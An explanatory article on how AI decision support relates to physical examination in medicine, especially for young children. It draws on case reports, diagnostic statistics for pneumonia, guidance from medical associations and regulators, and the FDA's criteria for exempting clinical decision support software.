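# AI Decision Support in Medicine: Consulting It or Letting It Replace the Examination

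## What an examination adds to an AI output

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. Some of it does one narrow job, such as assessing whether a mole looks like melanoma or calculating a drug dose. General-purpose chatbots now give patients and parents similar output at home. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year.

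In an examination, a clinician assesses the patient directly by looking, listening, touching, measuring, and asking questions that depend on the last answer or finding. AI output can add to an examination or replace it, and the difference matters most for patients who cannot speak for themselves.

### Two children

A three-year-old boy with asthma in Hangzhou, in eastern China, had started coughing again and was waking at night. According to a local newspaper report by 俞, 沈 and colleagues (2026), *3岁男童咳嗽咳喘 妈妈根据AI判断拒做检查 两天后拖成重症肺炎……*, his mother typed his allergy, asthma, and coughing and wheezing at night into an AI tool. Within seconds it returned a diagnosis of an acute asthma attack and advised her to use a nebuliser and asthma drugs, and to keep observing him once the symptoms eased. She took him to hospital mainly to collect the nebuliser medicine, where she read the prescription out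 from her phone.

The paediatrician, Li Lan, saw the boy's chest heaving as he breathed and heard moist crackles through the stethoscope, popping sounds that can mean fluid in the lungs. She told the mother that this pointed to pneumonia and advised a chest X-ray. The mother refused, saying that he was always like this during an attack and that too many X-rays would do him no good. Li prescribed two days of nebuliser medicine and told her to come straight back if anything changed. Two days later the boy had a fever and was struggling to breathe. Scans showed large areas of inflammation in both lungs, and the hospital admitted him with severe viral pneumonia and an added bacterial infection.

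The AI output clearly gave the mother something to set against the paediatrician's opinion, but we can't say it caused what happened. She believed the illness was asthma before she typed anything, and she had her own reason for refusing the X-ray. Li thinks the illness would not have become so serious if the family had listened earlier, which is plausible, but nobody can check it.

In a British case described in the New Statesman by a GP, an 18-month-old girl had run a fever of at least 39°C for four days. One hospital doctor saw an inflamed eardrum and prescribed amoxicillin. The next day she was covered in a rash, and a second doctor suspected an allergic reaction and switched the antibiotic. The rash got worse. When the GP examined her, she was sitting happily on her mother's lap, and neither ear showed any infection (eardrums can redden with a high fever, just as skin does). The GP diagnosed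 roseola, a viral infection that clears up by itself. The father then said that an AI had given the same diagnosis from a photograph of the rash.

Two doctors who had examined the child were wrong, and software given one photograph was right. The first doctor's error is more understandable because only a few spots were visible at that visit. The GP, and possibly the AI, had a much fuller rash to assess.

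Single reports like these show what can happen, but not how often it happens. A paediatrician sees the parents who arrive with a wrong answer on their phones, but not those who stayed home because a chatbot correctly advised a day of rest. Newspapers then choose among the cases that doctors remember.

### What the software has to go on

Decision support can use only the information it receives, which may be a typed history, as in Hangzhou, a medical record, an image or a signal. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes one system that classifies brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease and another that analyzes the audio of emergency calls to detect cardiac arrest. None of these inputs includes a crackle in the lungs unless someone has listened to the chest and recorded the finding, or a device has recorded the sound.

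Goldman, Cogan and Goldman (2026), in *Medical AI*, defend bedside medicine by arguing that an algorithm implicitly treats whatever is absent from the record as if it did not exist, so a hurried examination can lead to an output that looks precise and is wrong. They also predict that no future model will replace what happens between doctor and patient. The argument about missing data is much stronger, because it holds however good the model becomes. But the missing data can be collected in other ways. A chatbot can ask a parent to count breaths, and Cincinnati Children's, in *Study finds common physical exam findings unreliable for diagnosing pneumonia in children*, lists electronic stethoscopes and machine-learning tools that interpret breath sounds among the things worth studying next.

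*MedClarify* (2026) took written cases and hid one category of information at a time. Physical examination was one of the six categories. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model well behind today's best, diagnosed the cases less accurately when information was missing.

Written cases also usually contain information that nobody had when the patient arrived. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared how well models diagnosed the same hospital patients from different versions of the case. Models were about 13 percentage points more accurate with the kind of summaries used in benchmarks than with a reconstruction of what was known on arrival. A high score on such summaries is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well a model would diagnose a child who has just arrived. In the same audit, adding triage vital signs and earlier medical history to the patient's sex and main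 complaint improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Recording more routine data is evidently not the same as having a clinician pursue the complaint.

The software may also have no information about the place where the patient is being treated. The Hangzhou report includes a 32-year-old man who came to an emergency department in the middle of the night with a numb hand, demanding an MRI because an AI output had raised the possibility of a stroke. The department's first test for stroke is a CT scan, which is faster, and its MRI scanner was closed until morning. He eventually agreed to the CT, which showed neither bleeding nor an acute stroke, but still wanted the MRI.

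### After, within or instead of the examination

AI can relate to an examination in three ways, and much of the argument about medical AI comes from people having different ones in mind.

In consultative use, the clinician examines the patient, weighs the AI output as one piece of evidence, and decides. The World Medical Association's "physician-in-the-loop" rule, under which a licensed physician reviews an output before it affects care, fits this approach. If the software is wrong, the clinician's own findings may contradict it.

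AI can also interpret a single test within the examination, such as a heart tracing or a recording of breath sounds. An intensive-care physician interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* wanted AI to be "an extension of our physical exam", like ultrasound but used with more caution. The clinician may be unable to check the AI's reading directly, particularly if the software detects something no human can see or hear, but can still check whether it conflicts with the rest of the examination.

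Substitution means that a clinician uses the AI output in place of all or part of an examination they would otherwise have done. If the output is wrong, the clinician has no contrary finding, because nobody has looked for one.

The same product can be used in any of these ways. An AI that identifies rashes from photographs is consultative when a GP uses it after seeing the child, and a substitute when the parents use it to decide not to see the GP. The Hangzhou case is mixed because the boy had a good examination, but his mother let the AI's answer replace the X-ray that the examination had indicated.

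### Leaning on it too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor hears crackles, reads "asthma" on the screen and treats asthma. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when nobody checks the child's breathing again. Omissions are harder to spot afterwards because there is no bad recommendation on record.

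Under-reliance, the reverse, means rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. Hildt describes a trial in which software monitored calls to the Copenhagen emergency line and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not, apparently because they tended to disregard them. Nobody studied why they did so, but Hildt suggests a lack of trust in a system that gave no reasons, and its fairly high number of false alarms may have played a part.

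Telling clinicians to trust AI less would reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance, and telling them to trust it more would do the opposite. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) instead proposes "calibrated reliance", in which clinicians first think of possible diagnoses on their own, then weigh the software's output with everything else they know and investigate any conflict between the two. Sánchez presents this as a framework, not as a method that a trial has shown to work. The framework also leaves open how much weight to give one item of evidence, which can be expressed as a number.

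### How much a finding is worth

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 coughing children have pneumonia, so the chance for any one of them is 10%. A certain finding is present in 60 of the 100 children with pneumonia and in 180 of the 900 without it.

The finding's sensitivity is the share of sick children who have it, here 60%. Its specificity is the share of healthy children who lack it, here 80%. Its positive predictive value is the share of children with the finding who really are sick: 60 out of 240, or 25%. The likelihood ratio is the number by which the finding multiplies the odds of disease:

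likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is again 25%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 makes the disease less likely.

A test's predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is, though people often quote it as a fixed property of the test. *Diagnostic value of signs, symptoms and diagnostic tests for diagnosing pneumonia* (Schot, Dekker and colleagues, 2018) includes two studies that show this. In an American emergency-department study, 8.6% of the children had pneumonia, and crackles had a positive predictive value of 12.5%. In a Canadian study where 35.7% had pneumonia, the predictive value was 47%. Yet the two studies imply nearly the same likelihood ratio, about 1.5 and 1.6. The same applies to an AI output, so a predictive value measured in a specialist hospital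 will be too high for a village clinic where the disease is less common.

*Clinical Prediction Models for Pneumonia in Children Presenting to an Emergency Department* (2025) gives figures for the signs in the Hangzhou case. House, Amatya and colleagues recorded the findings in 386 children under five who came to a Nepalese hospital with fever or breathing complaints, and used lung ultrasound to establish who had pneumonia. About 32% did. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

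| Finding | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Share with pneumonia among children who had the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 96% | 1.1 | 34% |
| Fever | 87% | 1.0 | 33% |
| Wheezing | 22% | 1.1 | 34% |
| Oxygen saturation below 92% | 44% | 1.9 | 48% |
| Retractions (the chest drawing in with each breath) | 34% | 2.6 | 56% |
| Crackles | 47% | 2.7 | 56% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-ray | 68% | 19.6 | 90% |

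The cough that the Hangzhou mother typed in tells almost nothing about pneumonia, since nearly every child in such a department has one. Crackles move the chance from about a third to a little over a half. That is nowhere near a diagnosis, but it is a good reason to order the X-ray, which moves it much further. (A clear X-ray would not have settled the matter either: it missed about a third of the cases in Nepal.)

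House and colleagues concluded that no single clinical finding or combination of findings could reliably diagnose pneumonia. *Does This Child Have Pneumonia?* (2017), a review of 23 studies with 13,833 children, found no association between what clinicians heard when listening to the chest and pneumonia on X-ray. The most useful signs were an oxygen saturation of 96% or less (likelihood ratio 2.8) and visibly laboured breathing (likelihood ratio 2.1).

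Clinicians also disagree about what they find. Hooli, Reeder and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Physical Examination Findings in Youths Diagnosed With Pneumonia*, had two examiners see each of 252 children within an hour of each other. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when examiners agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest scores were 0.50 for wheezing and 0.49 for retractions, and no finding met the study's standard for acceptable reliability. All the children had already been diagnosed with pneumonia, so the study measures consistency, not accuracy. Still, a doctor who enters "crackles" into a decision-support tool is entering one person's judgement, and a colleague might have entered something else.

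The case for examining the patient therefore depends on several weak signs taken together, rather than on any one sign being decisive. The clinician can collect these signs, which a typed history lacks, and use them to choose the next test.

### Counting the same finding twice

*Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the usual rule for a series of tests, which is to multiply the starting odds by each test's likelihood ratio in turn. The rule is easy to misapply because it works only if each result brings new information.

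In the invented example, a doctor hears the finding, enters it into the software, and gets back a 25% chance of pneumonia. If the doctor then multiplies the odds by 3 again for having heard the finding in person, they go from 1 to 3 up to 1 to 1, a 50% chance, although nobody has learned anything new about the child. If the software had worked only from the parent's description and returned 10%, the doctor would be right to multiply the odds by 3. The doctor has to know what went into the output to use it properly.

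Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work this out for the general case in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already holds. When human and AI have equally strong evidence, the logarithm of each one's likelihood ratio should be weighted by 1/(1 + overlap). Both count in full when there is no overlap, but when overlap is complete each counts half, so together they carry the weight of one opinion. In their model, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if the person ignores a high overlap.

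Double counting and under-reliance can occur together, and can partly cancel out. Kong and colleagues applied the model to 643 people answering multiple-choice questions. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. These people were not clinicians, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found both errors in professional radiologists. The radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and neglected how far those predictions depended on information they already had.

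The Hangzhou case looks like a plain example of double counting, because the mother typed "asthma" and the AI, which had little else to go on, answered "asthma". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the general error as mistaking agreement between two sources for independent corroboration. The British father had better reason to be relieved when the GP and the AI agreed. Both had used the rash, so that evidence should count only once, but the GP had also looked in the girl's ears and seen how well she seemed, and had reached the diagnosis before hearing about the AI's.

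### Why young children make it harder

Li mentions that an old Chinese name for paediatrics is the "mute specialty", because young children can't fully and accurately describe what they feel. An adult with chest pain can answer a chatbot's follow-up questions and correct its misunderstandings. With a three-year-old, a doctor has to get much of that information by looking, listening and touching.

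Li has noticed that many parents, when describing a child's symptoms to an AI or a doctor, pick out those that fit what they already suspect and leave out others. A doctor gets the same selective account but can compare it with the child in the room. An AI that receives only the parent's words has no such check, so its answer reinforces the parent's suspicion.

Young children also get worse quickly. The Hangzhou boy went from a cough to severe pneumonia in two days, and an AI output based on his first day's symptoms was out of date well before the two days were up. An examination goes out of date too, so when Li couldn't get the X-ray she wanted, she asked the mother to keep watching him and to return if he changed. The family came back to the hospital that night because of his fever and laboured breathing, which a parent could notice.

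## How medical bodies draw the line

Medical associations have published a lot of guidance on AI since 2024, and nearly all of it leaves decisions about patients to humans. But a doctor who reads an AI output, finds it plausible and prescribes accordingly has made a decision, even if nobody has examined the patient. A professional rule can require a doctor to examine the patient or review the output, or it can require only that someone be accountable for the result.

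Most of the guidance is advisory. The World Medical Association (WMA) is a federation of national medical associations, and the American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors in the United States. Neither licenses doctors, so neither can bar a doctor from practising for ignoring its guidance on AI.

### Physician-in-the-loop

In October 2025, the WMA adopted its current statement, WMA (2025), and rescinded the previous one, WMA (2019). The new statement defines physician-in-the-loop as a stricter form of human oversight, in which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care and keep final authority over them. When a team treats the patient, the physician consults the other professionals but keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

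Read literally, this is very demanding. If a physician had needed to approve each cardiac-arrest alert in the Copenhagen trial before a dispatcher saw it, the approval could easily have taken more time than the software saved.

The WMA may have seen the difficulty, because its preamble accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, provided that humans remain accountable. It doesn't list those tasks, or explain how an AI can work independently if a physician must review all its outputs. The WMA seems to expect some clinical AI to do narrow jobs alone, without having settled where the review then happens. It probably doesn't mean only jobs that never affect treatment, such as scheduling, because it deals with administrative uses in a separate sentence and elsewhere wants a system's explainability to rise with its autonomy and the clinical risk.

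"Well-defined" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Estimating the chance of pneumonia in a coughing child is a well-defined task, and a later scan can check the outcome. The task is still well defined when the software has only a parent's typed message, without breath sounds or an oxygen level.

The WMA is firmer about responsibility. The physician always bears final responsibility for the diagnosis, the decision to treat and the treatment, although developers, hospitals and others also bear some responsibility. But the statement does not require the physician to examine the patient, so reading the AI's output alongside the medical record would be enough to comply.

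The clause on competence comes closer. The WMA wants physicians to maintain their core expertise to prevent deskilling, the loss of abilities that safe care depends on when tasks are left to AI. It suggests simulation-based refreshers, periodic skills maintenance and written procedures for when the AI fails, and it expects clinicians to be able to override a system and do essential tasks without it. Still, the WMA expects clinicians to be able to examine patients without requiring them to do so, and the ability may be hard to keep without practice. Disagreements among the examiners in Hooli and colleagues' study suggest that the skill is difficult even for people who use it. Occasional simulations seem a poor substitute for regular work with sick children.

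The WMA also holds that patients should, where feasible, be able to refuse AI-mediated interventions and ask for a human-only assessment. If a hospital has built AI so deeply into its systems that refusal is impossible, the WMA says the patient's data must instead stay anonymous and untraceable. That protects privacy, but it doesn't give a parent the physical examination they wanted for their child. A human-only assessment might not include an examination either, because a doctor could simply read the notes without AI. Someone also has to request the assessment, which a three-year-old can't do. The WMA calls for tailored safeguards for patients with reduced decision-making capacity, but it doesn't mention children.

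In a less prominent clause, the WMA calls for mechanisms to track AI recommendations and how they relate to final decisions, which could help expose automation bias. A hospital with such records could see how often its doctors accept an output unchanged. If the doctors also recorded their examination findings, the hospital could see how often they accepted an output that contradicted those findings.

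### The American Medical Association: direction, judgement, earned authority

In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, adopted the principle that AI should assist doctors and should not be an "autonomous decision-maker", in the words of the AMA's press release. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) quotes a resolution that commits the AMA to seek laws under which AI tools would work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". The American College of Physicians had taken a similar position two years earlier in a policy paper which, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024), says that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making.

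A doctor can direct a test without reviewing how it was done. Doctors order a blood count and act on the result without checking how the machine produced it, and they could order an AI assessment in the same way. The AMA presumably means more than this when it calls for oversight, but the phrase in the resolution does not specify how much more.

Some of the June policies would make a review better informed. Delegates asked the AMA to help establish standards for evidence attribution, evaluation and validation in decision support, and to encourage training in how to interpret these tools, according to AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. TechTarget reports that the planned standards also cover transparency and explainability. AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* lists separate recommendations, including clear labels on AI-generated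 outputs and disclosure of the algorithm's confidence level. These are sensible requests, but they would not prevent double counting, because neither a list of the studies behind an output nor a confidence score shows which of the patient's findings the software has already used.

In August, the AMA shifted its focus from the tools to doctors in a framework written with the Digital Medicine Society. A planning session in May aimed to name physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities", according to its agenda (Digital Medicine Society, 2026). The resulting framework, AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), lists five enduring responsibilities, which do not include examining patients: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading the evolution of medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing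 the profession.

The omission follows from the AMA framework's distinction between responsibilities, which endure, and tasks, which change with technology. The AMA states that it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, and listening to a chest is presumably a task rather than a responsibility. The AMA expects physicians to help define which work should stay with them and which can pass to other staff, patients or technology, so it leaves open much of the boundary that the planning session set out to draw.

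This is defensible, because the AMA describes clinical judgement as including the integration of evidence about a patient, and a doctor can't integrate evidence that nobody has collected. On that reading, the framework does imply an examination, though a nurse or a device might perform it. That may be the right result. A nurse who hears crackles and records them has supplied the examination finding that the Hangzhou mother's typed message lacked.

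A viewpoint published the same week in the medical journal JAMA rejects the idea that doctors should keep the decision at all. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes its argument that for "cognitive medical functions" AI alone will probably give better care than doctors working with or without AI. University of Pennsylvania researchers wrote it with Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill. The AMA remains adamant that humans must stay in the loop and that AI can't replace them, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

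If the JAMA viewpoint is right, keeping a physician in the loop will harm some patients, because a doctor with final authority will sometimes overrule a correct output. The two Khoslas have business interests in this field, which is a reason for care but doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is about reasoning, and someone still has to collect the information to reason from, so it challenges the doctor's final say much more strongly than it challenges the examination.

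In October 2026 the AMA itself went some way towards letting AI act. Its framework of 13 October covers agentic AI with clinical functions, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps instead of only giving advice. Kallur, writing in the National Law Review, quotes the central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework is not binding. It gives healthcare providers four questions to work through:

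- **Function:** What clinical job does the AI do, for which patients and in what setting?
- **Evidence and risk:** What shows that it can do the job for this population, and what happens if it fails?
- **Authority and oversight:** What may it do, under what conditions, and who supervises it?
- **Accountability:** Who is responsible, given each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm?

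Providers should keep revisiting the middle two questions as they monitor the system, so an AI can lose authority as well as gain it.

Suppose, for example, that a clinic wants an AI agent to answer parents' messages at night, and defines its function as deciding how soon a doctor should see a coughing child under five. The evidence has to come from similar children, and the figures from Nepal are discouraging, because a message that mentions only a cough and a fever isn't enough to tell which children have pneumonia. Failure could be serious, as the Hangzhou boy's two days at home showed. The clinic might therefore let the agent bring an appointment forward but never postpone one or advise a family to stay at home. The clinic, which set those permissions, would share responsibility with the developer, which knows more about how the system fails.

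The four questions don't mention an examination, but they lead to one in this case because the clinic asked what information the job requires. A clinic that accepted a high benchmark score as sufficient evidence could answer the same questions and let the agent reassure parents on its own.

The October framework fits awkwardly with the June policy, which rules out AI as an autonomous decision-maker. But the graded approach goes back to a standing AMA policy from 2019, which ties oversight to the risk of harm and benefit and includes the level of automation among the factors to consider. In November 2026 the AMA again separated AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. It also opposed licensing AI as a physician, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that it resolved to seek legal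 protection for doctors who decline to follow AI advice. The AMA seems to hold that software can earn authority over particular functions while only people practise medicine. That distinction will become harder to maintain if one product earns authority over enough functions to conduct a whole consultation.

### Guidance on the care of children

Much of this guidance is written for adult patients. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several medical societies, criticizes current imaging AI products and guidelines for focusing mainly on adults and often overlooking how children differ in physiology, development and clinical needs.

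The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (RCPCH), the UK professional body for children's doctors, likewise wants robust criteria before anyone reuses an adult technique for children. In its undated position statement, *Artificial intelligence*, the college also says that a human should review every AI response thoroughly and critically before anyone acts on it, and should check the sources by hand because language models invent citations. Trained professionals hold ultimate responsibility in all cases.

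This resembles physician-in-the-loop, except that the RCPCH does not require the reviewer to be a physician. It would fit a children's ward better than the WMA's wording, since nurses there act on many outputs. The college made the rule because AI makes errors when it summarises or generates text. Careful reading can catch many such errors, including a fabricated reference or a dose that doesn't match the child's weight. It is less likely to catch the error when a parent leaves out the important symptom and the answer is reasonable given what they typed, because exposing that error requires new information about the child.

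The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) asks less of the individual clinician. In AACAP's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* (2026), which its council approved in June, the academy recommends testing in diverse real-world settings, disclosure to families when clinicians use AI, and regulation to ensure that automated systems don't withhold needed care or override clinical judgement. It sets no duty to examine the child or to review each output. (A note at the foot of the statement discloses that AI assisted in creating it.)

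In a separate release, AACAP sets a more general standard, that decisions about a child's mental health treatment must rest on clinical expertise and "a thorough evaluation" of the needs of the child and family. Nothing suggests that this standard lapses when a clinician uses software. But a psychiatric evaluation consists largely of conversation and observation, and a chatbot can hold a conversation. The academy's AI statement would be more useful if it said whether a child's exchange with a chatbot may count as part of the evaluation.

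In July 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics made an agreement with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Access to better sources doesn't help a paediatrician decide when a child needs an examination, though it may well improve what the paediatrician reads.

### Rules that mention the examination

Most rules that do mention the examination come from regulators, who wrote them to govern ordinary practice or to decide what a doctor may do by telephone or video.

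The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors in the UK. Its core guidance, *Good Medical Practice*, requires doctors to assess a patient's condition adequately, physically examine the patient where necessary, and prescribe only when they have adequate knowledge of the patient's health. These duties apply whether or not the doctor has consulted an AI, and the GMC can act against a doctor who seriously breaches them.

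Under India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020), if a physical examination is critical to a remote consultation, the doctor should not proceed until the patient can have one in person. AI may help the doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage the patient, but it may not counsel or prescribe, and the doctor must deliver the final advice or prescription directly. A doctor may consult a child remotely only if an adult is present, and must establish that adult's identity. In an emergency, the doctor must advise the patient to see a doctor in person as soon as possible.

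Japan has the bluntest rule. Article 20 of its 1948 Medical Practitioners' Act forbids doctors to treat a patient or issue a prescription without personally examining the patient. In a 1997 notice on remote care, the health ministry interpreted examination broadly, accepting questioning, looking, touching, listening or any other means, as long as the result is enough for a provisional diagnosis by the standards of modern medicine. In a 2018 notice, the ministry added that a doctor who uses AI still makes the diagnosis and bears final responsibility for it.

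The Japanese definition is useful because it depends on whether the doctor has learned enough about the patient, regardless of the equipment used. A video call might be sufficient for the British girl with roseola, because her rash and good spirits were visible. A doctor on a video call would have missed the Hangzhou boy's crackles unless someone had put an electronic stethoscope on his chest. The word "personally" sets a further limit, since a doctor who only approves a diagnosis that software made from a form has hardly examined the patient.

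In 2024, the national federation of US state medical boards, which license doctors, issued guidance that emphasizes a doctor's reasoning. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should also document the reasons. This standard requires more than a signature, but a doctor could still build a respectable rationale from the record alone. In November 2026, the federation and the AMA published the proceedings of a joint forum. The announcement, which cfelixcpa (2026) reposted as *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, lists oversight, liability and preparing the workforce as priorities.

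The table compares the main texts by what they require when a doctor has an AI output about a patient.

| Text | Examination | Review of the output | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMA, 2025 | Not required | A physician reviews every output | The physician finally, with shares for others |
| AMA, August 2026 | Not required | Physicians help define where oversight is essential | The physician, for clinical judgement |
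| AMA, October 2026, as summarised by Kallur | Not among the four questions | The provider sets it for each function | Each party, by its control and knowledge |
| RCPCH | Not required | A human reviews every response | Trained professionals |
| AACAP, 2026 | Not required | Not required | Not specified |
| GMC, *Good Medical Practice* | Where necessary | No separate rule | The doctor |
| India, 2020 | In person, if critical to the consultation | The doctor gives the final advice or prescription | The doctor |
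| Japan, Article 20 and notices | Always, by any sufficient means | The doctor makes the diagnosis | The doctor |

### "Final responsibility" at the bedside

A doctor can comply with both physician-in-the-loop and the RCPCH's rule without examining the patient. For example, two doctors on night shifts might each have a coughing three-year-old and a software output that gives asthma as the likely diagnosis. One prescribes a nebuliser after reading the output and the triage notes and finding them consistent. The other listens to the child's chest first. Both doctors comply, because each reviewed the output, had final authority and will answer for a mistake.

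Critics can fairly object that "final responsibility" establishes who is accountable for an error but not how a doctor can avoid one. Responsibility does affect conduct somewhat, because a doctor who expects to answer for a missed pneumonia has a reason to listen for it. But that reason is strongest when the doctor suspects that the output is wrong, and automation bias often prevents that suspicion. The reason also weakens if a hospital has one doctor approve outputs for more patients than that doctor could possibly see, which leaves the doctor responsible for decisions without enough time to make them properly.

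Associations have good reason to write in general terms, because one statement has to cover a radiologist who never meets the patient, a psychiatrist talking to a teenager and a GP with a feverish toddler. A duty to examine every patient would make no sense for the radiologist. A compulsory list of signs wouldn't work well either, because the signs of pneumonia are so weak that a committee would struggle to choose which to include, and it would have to revise the list as new devices appeared.

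This explains why the WMA doesn't prescribe a chest examination for every cough, but not why it leaves examination out altogether. The GMC's "where necessary" is just as general and causes the radiologist no trouble, yet it gives the doctor on the night shift a definite question to consider, whether this child needs an examination. A coughing three-year-old with a possible chest infection plainly does. The phrase leaves room for error and later argument, but it directs the doctor's attention to the child as well as the output.

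Hospitals are better placed than a world federation to write the detailed rules. Under the AMA's October framework, a hospital would decide what each AI function may do. It could bar its asthma software from supporting a decision to send a child home until a clinician has recorded the child's breathing rate, oxygen saturation and chest sounds. If the software then used those findings, the doctor would also know not to count them a second time. But the framework does not require such a rule, so a hospital could adopt all four questions without requiring anyone to listen to the child's chest.

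## The US legal test for software a doctor can check

US device law applies to the software, unlike medical associations' rules, which apply to doctors. How the law treats decision support depends largely on whether a doctor could check the reasons behind a recommendation.

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the legal definition of a medical device, which determines what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) lists five categories of software that the Act removed from the definition, including some clinical decision support. A company can sell software in these categories without FDA first reviewing whether it works. FDA can require evidence before software that is still a device goes on sale.

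### The four criteria

Decision support falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria. The developer must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical guidelines;
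3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

FDA's interpretation matters a great deal because the test's wording is so general. The current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which FDA issued on 6 January and reissued with corrections on 29 January. It isn't binding, but developers use it to judge whether they need FDA's permission.

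Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses images or sounds from a patient. FDA counts a photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was not taken for that purpose, so an app that identified the British girl's rash from a photograph would be a device. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough is also a device. But if a doctor listens to a chest and types "crackles", the typed word is medical information, which exempt software may use. Exempt software therefore depends on findings someone has already recorded.

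The boundary is less clear for repeated measurements. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally don't count as a pattern, but hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do.

For criterion 2, FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, to support the relevance of the information. A list of treatments for a child whose record says "asthma" would easily qualify, but a heart-risk calculator that also used genetic variants of no established relevance would not qualify.

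Criterion 3 limits the audience to health professionals, including nurses and respiratory therapists. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, so a product for parents like the Hangzhou mother couldn't use this exemption. However, FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some patient software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision adds no policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers.

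FDA recommends that developers meet criterion 4 by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and what information is missing for the particular patient. One of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails only this criterion. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases, but the doctor can't see which parts of the record it used, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which variables mattered most.

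### What changed from 2022

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) held that software offering one specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a specific disease, failed criterion 3 because it directed the doctor instead of supporting a decision. Software offering a list of options could pass.

FDA still holds that software giving only a single recommendation fails criterion 3. But since January 2026 it has said it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and a calculator for the risk of future heart problems. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says such software can be "non-device", but Covington is more accurate in saying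 that FDA has changed only its enforcement and not its interpretation of the law. FDA could therefore resume enforcement without Congress changing the Act.

The other main change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022, software for time-critical decisions failed both criterion 3 and criterion 4. FDA has now removed urgency from criterion 3 and moved its discussion of automation bias to criterion 4, where its objection to such software is that a doctor in a hurry can't review anything. The version of 6 January still mentioned urgency under criterion 3. Lawyers at Polsinelli noticed this within two days and guessed that it was an oversight (*Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, National Law Review, 2026). FDA deleted the wording on 29 January.

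This matters in practice because FDA's leniency towards single recommendations covers only software that meets the other three criteria, so software that gives an urgent single recommendation still doesn't qualify.

### A coughing child's record

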